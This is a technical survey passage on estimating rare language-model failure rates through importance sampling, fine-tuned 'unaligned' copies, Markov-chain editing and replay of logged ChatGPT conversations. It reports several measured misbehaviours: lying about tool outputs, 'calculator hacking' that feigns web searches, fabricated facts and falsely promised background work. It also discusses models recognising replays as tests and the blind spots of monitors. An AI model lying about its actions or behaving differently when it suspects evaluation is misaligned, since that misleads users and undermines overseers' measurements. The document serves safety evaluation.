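Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events and could check their answers. They used 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with responses of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events required a chosen token to appear somewhere in the response. Others required three tokens, or a profanity classifier score above a cutoff.

They chose single tokens because the true rate is easy to calculate. As the model writes an ordinary response, they can add up the probability it gives the chosen token at each position, stopping if the token appears. Every response then adds a small positive number to the estimate, whereas counting appearances would give zero for almost every response. About a million responses gave the rate of an event as rare as 4 in a billion with a relative error below 1 per cent. Counting would have taken about 25 billion responses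 to get within 10 per cent.

Their method, Iterative Unalignment, starts with a copy of the target and adjusts the copy's parameters in small steps to increase a score. The score rises as the event becomes more likely, but includes a penalty for departing from the target. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns to produce the event in only a few ways and the estimate is far too low, but if it is too strong, the event stays rare. They adjust the penalty during training according to how unequal the weights are.

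For 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small and events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 responses from the trained copy to estimate the rate within a factor of ten in 95 per cent of repeated runs. Counting needed about 92 million responses. With training the copy included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as counting, and more than 800 times as efficient at all three response lengths tested.

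The gains were much smaller for more complicated events. With training included, the largest gain was 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order, both for events that occur a few times in a million responses or less often. For events that occur about once in 10,000 responses, the method took more computation than counting. On one profanity event, it needed 64 responses where counting needed about 35,000, but by Yang and colleagues' timings, training took 213 seconds and counting would have taken about 160. Real failures are probably more like the complicated events, since there are many ways to write a harmful answer.

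They also found that a common measure of accuracy can favour bad estimates. Under mean squared relative error, the penalty is only 1 for an estimate of zero but 81 for an estimate ten times too high. By this measure, their greatest improvement over counting was on an event with a rate near 10⁻¹⁰, even though their estimates for that event were the worst, widely scattered and mostly too low. They therefore measured errors in orders of magnitude, which penalises severe underestimates heavily.

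### Where the first failures come from

Yang and colleagues criticise methods that need examples of the failure in advance, including that of Angell and colleagues. If a failure occurs once in 100 million responses, collecting examples is itself a rare-event problem. They left Angell and colleagues' method out of their experiments for this reason, so no direct comparison exists.

The criticism is only partly fair. Angell and colleagues needed examples of failures in order to choose among their sources, but they could get them from modified models that failed often. A developer with logs may also have examples of failures that older models have produced, but it would have none of new kinds of failure.

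Iterative Unalignment needs a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, but it needs no examples. If the failure is a single token, the obvious score is that token's probability. For an agent that obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring only the delete command. This score is too broad because it is also high for harmless attempts to delete without the permissions. The grader can reject those attempts, so they only waste samples. A score that is too narrow is worse because it leaves some ways of failing out of the sample, and the penalty can't restore them.

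### Editing responses step by step

Dorman and colleagues use only the target model. They start with one of its responses, cut it at a random point and have the target rewrite the rest. They accept or reject the new version with a probability that favours high scores on a chosen measure. Repeating this many times gives a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. They run the chain with several strengths of this preference and combine the results to recover the original distribution. The target's probabilities cancel out of the calculation, so the basic method works even for someone who can only request completions.

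They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, measuring how often it wrote text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, they estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could detect with the same number of tokens. Nobody knows the true values of probabilities this small. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the estimates changed by nearly 100%, so these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

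The chain also produced failures that few people would have thought to look for. Some of the least readable responses repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a fairly high probability. A source built from examples of ordinary difficult prose might have missed such responses.

The measure has to change gradually to show when the chain is getting closer to a failure. A grader that outputs only "failure" or "no failure" gives almost no guidance, so Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother measure that correlates with the failure.

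Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on five single-token events. They gave the Markov chain 1.38 times as much compute as their own method, including training.

| True rate | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

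The Markov chain never produced any of the three rarest events, but this may reflect the settings more than the method. Yang and colleagues used the same range of preference strengths for every event, and even the two events that the chain did produce were only about 2 and 6 times as common as in ordinary sampling. A stronger preference might have produced the others.

### Extending a trend

Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, uses a modified version of the target but no importance weights. At each token, it blends the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

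blended score = α · target's score + (1 − α) · modified version's score.

At α = 0 this is the modified version, which fails often, and at α = 1 it is the target. The user measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, fits a straight line and extends it to α = 1.

Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that the model had never complied with in 100 tries, they tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method ranked the requests as accurately as counting did with up to 30 times as many responses, and more accurately than importance sampling did. The importance sampling here drew directly from the modified version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used. A good ranking doesn't show that the estimated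 rates are right, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low.

The method relies on the line being straight. Its developers observed that the line was roughly straight for failure rates below 50 per cent, but they say it may not be in other settings. If the line bends, more samples will make the estimate more precise without removing the error, so the method is not statistically consistent.

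The extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. Suppose that with 100 responses at each point, the failure rate is 30 per cent at α = 0.5 and 3 per cent at α = 0.6. Extending the line through these points gives a rate of 3 in a million at α = 1. If the second sample had contained one failure instead of three, which is not unusual, the estimate would have been 243 times lower. The developers used more closely spaced points, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

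One critic objected that the modified version may fail in different ways from the target. Suppose the target uses one insult once in a million responses and a second insult once in 100,000. The modified version uses the first insult constantly and the second almost never. As α rises, the measured rate falls along with the first insult's rate, and the line ends near one in a million, while the true rate is 11 in a million. The critic suggested limiting how much more likely the modified version can make any token than the target does, so that its failures don't hide the target's own.

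Importance sampling has the same weakness when the mix of failures is uneven. With importance weights, though, a large enough sample would include the second insult and correct the estimate, as long as the source can produce that insult.

### What this means for old logs

In all these experiments, the source was the target itself or a closely related model. Successive releases of a commercial model may differ in training data, size, tokenizer, style and safety training. Using a log of an older release's responses may therefore save much less than the 10 to 20 times or 800 times in these experiments, or be worse than counting.

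A log could still help with a derived source, because the logged failures could serve as the examples that Yang and colleagues say are hard to obtain, and the logged contexts show what users ask. A developer could also apply switching to the log by keeping the first 50 tokens of each old response and having the target write the rest. The weight would then depend on 50 tokens instead of several hundred, though the grader would have to label the new responses. None of these studies tested this.

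A developer can also use a derived source to check whether a log is good enough to reweight. The developer draws failures from the modified target and computes each one's probability under the target and under the older model. If many of them are far less likely under the older model than under the target, the log will rarely contain such failures. The developer can then weight the failures to match the target's own mix, estimate their average weight relative to the log, and use that average to estimate the log's relative error. The check follows from the formulas, but nobody has tested it on successive releases, and it can't detect failures that the modified target doesn't produce either.

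## Replaying logged conversations with the new model

OpenAI uses replay, which it calls deployment simulation, and publishes some of the forecasts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They counted failures without importance weights, so their results concern fairly common failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. But the experiments show how well old contexts can stand in for new ones, which matters for rarer failures too.

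### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and write a grading prompt for each one.
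4. Freeze the grading prompts, grade every response, and record the share of failures in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real responses and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Each sample is a single response, so the rates are per response, not per conversation. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the earlier models, graded the responses.

Let f(c) be the probability that the new model fails in context c. Replay estimates Σ D_old(c) f(c), while the rate in the new deployment is Σ D_new(c) f(c). Neither formula needs response weights, but a mismatch between contexts remains:

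error = Σ [D_old(c) − D_new(c)] f(c).

This is zero if the two distributions are the same, and small if the contexts that became more common are about as risky as those that became less common.

Logged contexts differ from those the new model will encounter, partly because people's use of the product changes, and partly because a logged conversation contains the older model's earlier responses. If the older model refused a harmful request, many users may have given up, so the log would contain few of the follow-up questions that a more compliant model would receive. Williams and colleagues simulate only one response per context. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

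Their sample also left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, requests through OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They applied the same filters to the real traffic after release, so the comparison could not reveal a failure that occurs mainly in those settings.

### What the forecasts got right

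For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate or extremism, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Two simpler forecasts served as baselines for the simulation. One assumes each behaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the last one. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI evaluation made of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. The evaluation covers nine kinds of harmful content.

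Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
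| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the three releases, the real rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

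For the rarest categories, correctly predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. The simulation predicted that extremism would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With about 200,000 contexts, that is a difference of about one response, so the correct prediction may have been luck.

Over all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that common and rare behaviours stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times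 larger.

### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Without the poor forecast for fabricated facts, it would have favoured the simulation. The good forecast for lying about tools moved the average almost as far in the simulation's favour. Extremism affected the average about 70 times less than fabricated facts did, so we can learn almost nothing about rare failures from the test.

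The simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues suspect that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate barely changes. A no-change forecast is also hard to beat when rates change little, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours' rates will change.

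The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The real rate was also triple GPT-5.2's 11.0, while a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a steep fall. Chance can't explain the error, because a sample of 200,000 should have contained about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

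### The preregistration

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study, publicly recording their forecasts and statistical tests before seeing the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts with the same categories and tests. The main analysis uses the new forecasts, which they made after the release but before anyone on the team looked at the real rates on 21 April.

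After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the forecasts it was comparing with the simulation. One was a bug in the code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's real rate was 322.3, so the wrong number had made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

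Williams and colleagues report the tests at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

To calculate p, they reversed the signs of the nine categories' score differences in every possible combination. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed differences did, which gives p = 0.047.

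This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it does not count as confirmation. A preregistered test is convincing because the researchers fix every input before they know the outcome, and here they corrected one afterwards. The correction made their own method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect they chose it for its effect. Still, the only forecasts they made before the release did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin.

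### Separating the two kinds of mismatch

A forecast can be wrong because the old contexts differ from the new ones, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 had its own logs, Williams and colleagues could separate these errors by replaying it on contexts from its own deployment:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's contexts ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's contexts) × (rate on GPT-5.4's contexts ÷ real rate).

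All the rates are for GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the context mismatch by comparing two simulations that differ only in their contexts. The second measures the environment mismatch by comparing a simulation with real use on contexts from the same deployment. The two mismatches can partly cancel, which makes a forecast look better than the simulation behind it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses through different software from the software used for real traffic. They have since fixed this.

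A developer can't calculate these ratios for a new model before release, but it can check the environment by replaying the older model on its own logs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold. The larger errors were in rarer categories, and chance could explain most of them. A good result for the older model doesn't guarantee one for the new model, which may use tools in ways the simulation handles badly.

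While improving its simulation pipeline, OpenAI also changed it too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would be marked as harassment. In July, OpenAI forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, although its simulations found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment. To keep forecasts comparable, a developer could run the old pipeline alongside the new one for a release or two.

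The 2.5-fold limit on context mismatch is encouraging, but it comes from two closely related models. Contexts also drift within a single deployment. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found the rate varied more within one deployment than between successive ones, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. They sampled contexts from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been better.

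Using logs from a shorter period makes estimates of rare failure rates less precise. If a developer keeps only the last fifth of its contexts, the relative error from chance grows by a factor of about 2.2. Replaying each remaining context five times makes up for this only if failures depend mostly on chance in the response. If a few dangerous contexts cause most failures, repeating the others adds little.

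### Simulating tools

A realistic environment is much harder to build when the model uses tools. An agent working on code may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files, websites or services that have changed since the conversation was logged. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also risk causing the harms the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator and GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulator had access to the restored code and past tool calls described earlier, a record of the original session, and read-only access to some network services. The record helps it reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that fails to respond, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead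 to misbehaviour.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to those in the real sessions.

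A score near 50 per cent can mean that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is weak. The team improved both the judge's and the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, which makes a weak judge less likely but doesn't rule it out. The test measures realism on typical sessions, so it can miss a simulator's failure to produce rare situations. If an agent misbehaves only when a rare combination of faults leaves it with unexpected permissions, the simulator could be convincing in nearly every session and still almost never produce that combination.

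### Whether the model can recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It classified as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations. They also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and found them in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of replayed ones and between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of conversations in two groups of alignment evaluations.

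For ordinary failures, this is a substantial advantage over artificial tests. But the team tested GPT-5.2 on replayed conversations from its own deployment, and a newer model might detect that it didn't write the earlier responses. Even if the averages are similar, a model could also behave differently in a few replayed conversations, which would be enough to distort an estimate of a one-in-a-million failure rate.

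### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to a developer's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 WildChat contexts with each of three newer models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

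*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The old contexts could still elicit a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, did it at similar rates on WildChat contexts and in real use.

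For six behaviours that depend on tools or long tasks, such as falsely promising to work in the background, the estimates' errors were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. This is probably because WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. In Williams and colleagues' tests, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the effect varied by behaviour, and that hiding the reasoning made the error for concealed uncertainty about three times larger.

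With only 1 million conversations, WildChat is also too small for the rarest failures, however well it matched current use.

### How rare a new behaviour the audit can find

The forecasts cover only behaviours that someone has already described. To look for others, Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if they had been using it then, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. They also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after that model's release and found nothing new.

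How rare could a new behaviour be and still have escaped? They assumed that the audit finds every behaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new behaviours. To keep the total chance of missing any of them below 5 per cent, each may have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If a behaviour has rate θ, the number of cases in N responses has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Nθ. The threshold is then the λ that satisfies

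Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ/k! = 0.005, with k from 0 to 9.

The solution is λ ≈ 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives about 2.9 per 100,000. The same calculation for a simulation of 200,000 contexts gives 10 per 100,000. Detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million responses would take 200 million contexts.

The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with 10 cases is strong. OpenAI tested something similar with its monitor for coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind nobody had thought of. Fewer than half of the cases the monitor had rated 3 still received that rating, although 95 per cent were rated at least 2. Human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these cases.

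### Grader errors

Even for known behaviours, mistakes by the grader set a limit on how rare a failure replay can measure. If the grader catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share e of good responses, the measured rate is

m = sθ + e(1 − θ).

With the numbers used earlier, where θ is 10⁻⁶, s is 1 and e is 10⁻⁵, m is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The measured rate rises only from 11 to 12 in a million if the next model fails twice as often, and falls only to 10 in a million if it never fails. Comparing two models with the same grader therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the false alarms hide most of the change.

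The comparison can also mislead if the grader makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. In the GPT-5.5 simulation, the rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise. OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal information from conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. A grader might, for instance, treat an altered name as an invented one.

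In principle, the developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (m − e)/(s − e).

But to keep the error in θ below 10 per cent, it would need to know e to within 10⁻⁷, which would take about a billion responses known to be good.

Human review of the flagged responses is much cheaper. In 100 million replays, the grader would flag about 1,100 responses, of which 100 would be true failures. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms, the failure count would rise from 100 to 110, an error of 10 per cent, which a developer could accept for most decisions.

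Reviewing flagged responses doesn't recover failures that the grader missed. OpenAI tested its coding monitor on 21 real sessions that people had rated as severity 3, and the monitor caught them 97.6 per cent of the time. On 63 borderline sessions, it caught 69 per cent. Missing 31 per cent of failures makes the estimate 31 per cent too low, a much smaller error than the elevenfold overestimate from false alarms. But somebody had already found the failures in these test sessions, and a grader may miss far more of the failures that are hard to recognise.

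### Reweighting the contexts

If a developer knows how the new contexts will differ from the old ones, it can correct for the change by weighting each replayed context by D_new(c)/D_old(c). Suppose agent tasks made up 1 per cent of the old contexts and will make up 5 per cent of the new ones. The new model fails 10 times in a million on agent tasks and 0.1 times in a million on everything else. An unweighted replay would give a failure rate of about 0.20 in a million, but the real rate will be about 0.60. Giving agent tasks a weight of 5 and the other contexts a weight of 95/99 corrects the estimate.

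The correction makes the estimate noisier, because most failures come from the small group with large weights. In this example the developer needs about 4.4 times as many replays as it would with a sample of the new contexts. It could reduce this number by replaying more agent tasks.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the new distribution before release. The developer can forecast the share of each kind of use, but if it expects agent tasks to make up 3 per cent of contexts and they make up 5 per cent, its estimate will be a third too low however many contexts it replays. Weighting by kind of use also assumes that tasks within each kind stay equally risky. If users give the new model larger coding projects than before, the estimate will still be wrong even if the developer forecasts the share of coding correctly.

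Early users could provide a sample of new contexts. The developer could then train a classifier to tell equal numbers of old and new contexts apart. If the classifier gives a context probability s of being new, its estimated weight is s/(1 − s). This requires far fewer conversations than counting failures, because every context helps train the classifier, whether or not the model fails in it. But the weights will be least reliable for unusual contexts, where many rare failures may occur. Early users may also differ from everyone else. Williams and colleagues sampled old contexts uniformly and did not try any such correction.

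Reweighting the old log cannot estimate how often the new model fails in a use that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the new model can control a user's computer, which no older model could do. If this use accounts for 2 per cent of new contexts and the model fails there 50 times in a million, it adds one in a million to the overall failure rate. From the log alone, the developer can conclude only that this use adds between zero and 2 percentage points to the failure rate. To narrow that range, the developer needs contexts in which people use the new ability, from testers or a limited release.

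## Oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong

Most logged conversations carry almost no risk, so if a developer replays a uniform sample, the new model will behave well in nearly all of them. The developer can sample more of the dangerous conversations if it can predict which ones they are, and older models' failures are an obvious basis for the prediction. DeepMind researchers tested this idea on simulated agents in 2018, and YouTube uses a version of it to measure how many videos break its rules. No published study seems to have tried it on successive releases of a language model.

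### Training a risk score on old failures

The developer labels each logged context according to whether the older model's response failed, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the context alone. If the older model failed once in 100,000 responses, a log of 100 million graded responses supplies about 1,000 failures to learn from. A small classifier can then score the whole log for much less than it would cost to replay and grade it. The estimate takes four steps:

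1. Give each of the N logged contexts a risk score above zero.
2. Turn the scores into selection probabilities q(c) that add up to 1.
3. Draw n contexts with these probabilities, have the new model write a fresh response to each, and grade the responses.
4. Give each failure the weight (1/N)/q(c), add up the weights and divide by n.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. As in other importance sampling, poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Doubling every score changes nothing, so it doesn't matter if the older model failed a hundred times as often as the new one, as long as the same contexts are relatively risky for both.

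A classifier can also memorise its training data, giving high scores to the exact contexts that failed and low scores to similar ones. The developer would then mostly replay old failures. Testing the classifier on contexts outside its training data would reveal this.

### The square-root rule

It seems natural to pick each context in proportion to its risk, but that is usually a mistake. Let D(c) be the context's share of the deployment, which is 1/N for a logged context, and let f(c) be the probability that the new model fails there. The variance of the estimate is

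(1/n)(Σ D(c)² f(c)/q(c) − θ²).

Only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any q that adds up to 1 satisfies

Σ D(c)² f(c)/q(c) ≥ (Σ D(c)√f(c))²,

and the two sides are equal when q(c) is proportional to D(c)√f(c). A context that is 100 times as likely to fail should therefore be picked only 10 times as often. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove this rule for agents whose behaviour is partly random.

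If each context always produces the same outcome, f is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root, so the rule gives the perfect proposal described earlier, which draws only failures. If outcomes are random and the developer samples contexts in proportion to D(c)f(c), the weights are θ/f(c) and the sum is Σ D(c)θ = θ, the same value as under uniform sampling. So when every context has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to risk is no more precise than counting, even with perfect knowledge of the risks. It finds many more failures, but an occasional failure in a low-risk context has a weight so large that it cancels the benefit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of very low error rates on benchmark problems, gives the proportional rule as optimal, which is correct only when each problem has a fixed outcome.

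### A worked example with two groups

Suppose the score puts 0.1 per cent of contexts in a high-risk group, where the new model fails once in 100 responses. In the other 99.9 per cent, the low-risk group, it fails once in 10 million. The overall rate is

θ = 0.001 × 10⁻² + 0.999 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

In 10,000 uniform replays, the developer should expect 0.1 failures. If it replays 5,000 contexts from each group instead, it should expect 50, nearly all from the high-risk group. This is stratified sampling, and the estimate multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of contexts:

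estimate = 0.001 × (high-risk failures/5,000) + 0.999 × (low-risk failures/5,000).

In 1,999 out of every 2,000 runs, the low-risk group produces no failures. The developer then gets an estimate near one in 100,000 and calculates a standard error of 14 per cent from the 50 failures it saw, but the true standard error is 46 per cent. In the other run, a single low-risk failure adds 0.999/5,000, or about 0.0002, which raises the estimate about twentyfold. These rare runs account for about 90 per cent of the variance.

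The table gives the results of dividing the 10,000 replays in other ways.

| High-risk replays | Low-risk replays | Expected failures | Error usually calculated | True error | One low-risk failure adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (as in the log) | 9,990 | 0.1 | none, as there are no failures | 313% | 10 × θ |
| 2,400 (square-root rule) | 7,600 | 24 | 20% | 41% | 13 × θ |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 14% | 46% | 20 × θ |
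| 9,900 (proportional to risk) | 100 | 99 | 10% | 313% | 990 × θ |

Below the second row, the calculated error falls while the true error rises. A developer who judged the design by the number of failures found or by the calculated error would choose the last row.

The square-root rule is about 58 times as efficient as counting here, and the even split is about 46 times as efficient. Both gains depend on the risk being concentrated, because no choice of contexts would help if every context had the same chance of failing.

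### Defensive mixtures

The jumps come from contexts that the score makes unlikely to be picked. A defensive mixture, introduced earlier for whole responses, limits them by picking a share λ of contexts uniformly from the log and the rest according to the score:

q(c) = λD(c) + (1 − λ)q_score(c).

No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so one failure can add at most 1/(λn) to the estimate. The variance can't be much more than 1/λ times that of counting, however bad the score is.

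Suppose the scores are so extreme that 9,999 of the 10,000 replays come from the high-risk group. A failure in the one low-risk replay would raise the estimate to nearly 1, and the true error is about 3,100 per cent. Picking a tenth of the contexts uniformly reduces the error to about 100 per cent and the largest jump to about 100 times θ. Picking half uniformly is almost the same as the even split in the table, with an error of 46 per cent and a twentyfold jump.

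The mixture makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them. To keep the largest jump no bigger than θ, the developer needs at least 1/(λθ) replays, or about 200,000 when λ is 0.5. With counting, the developer can expect the first failure after only half as many replays.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues developed the closest forerunner of this method to estimate how often trained agents fail in two simulators. In the first, the agent drives a car around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, it controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing pose, and it fails if the body falls over. The track or starting pose corresponds to the context, and the randomness in what happens next corresponds to the randomness in the model's response.

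The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes after training on fewer than 300,000 episodes, so the finished agent's failures were too rare to train a predictor. The researchers instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker, but left out the very beginning, when it failed constantly. The predictor received the track or pose, the stage of training and, where relevant, how much random noise training had added to the agent's actions, so it could learn which situations were dangerous and how the danger changed as the agent improved.

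To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent on the one the predictor rated riskiest, repeating this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew random tracks or poses one at a time, accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and ran the agent on those they accepted. They weighted each failure by the inverse of its acceptance probability. They then rescaled the total using the average acceptance probability over a much larger sample, which they could compute without running any episodes.

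| Median or typical number of episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95 per cent of runs. The paper reports savings of 198-fold and 3,100-fold for finding a failure, but 14-fold and 34-fold for estimating the rate. An estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, while a search can succeed by finding the same kind every time. Including the time to train the predictor, the search for a humanoid failure was 61 times faster than random testing, and the driving search was 27 times faster.

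The researchers also tried rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. One agent had learned to handle all of its old failures but still failed in other situations. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation also reuses prompts that caused earlier failures, without reweighting them, and Williams and colleagues found it less accurate than uniform replay. Old failures may therefore be more useful for training a score than as a test.

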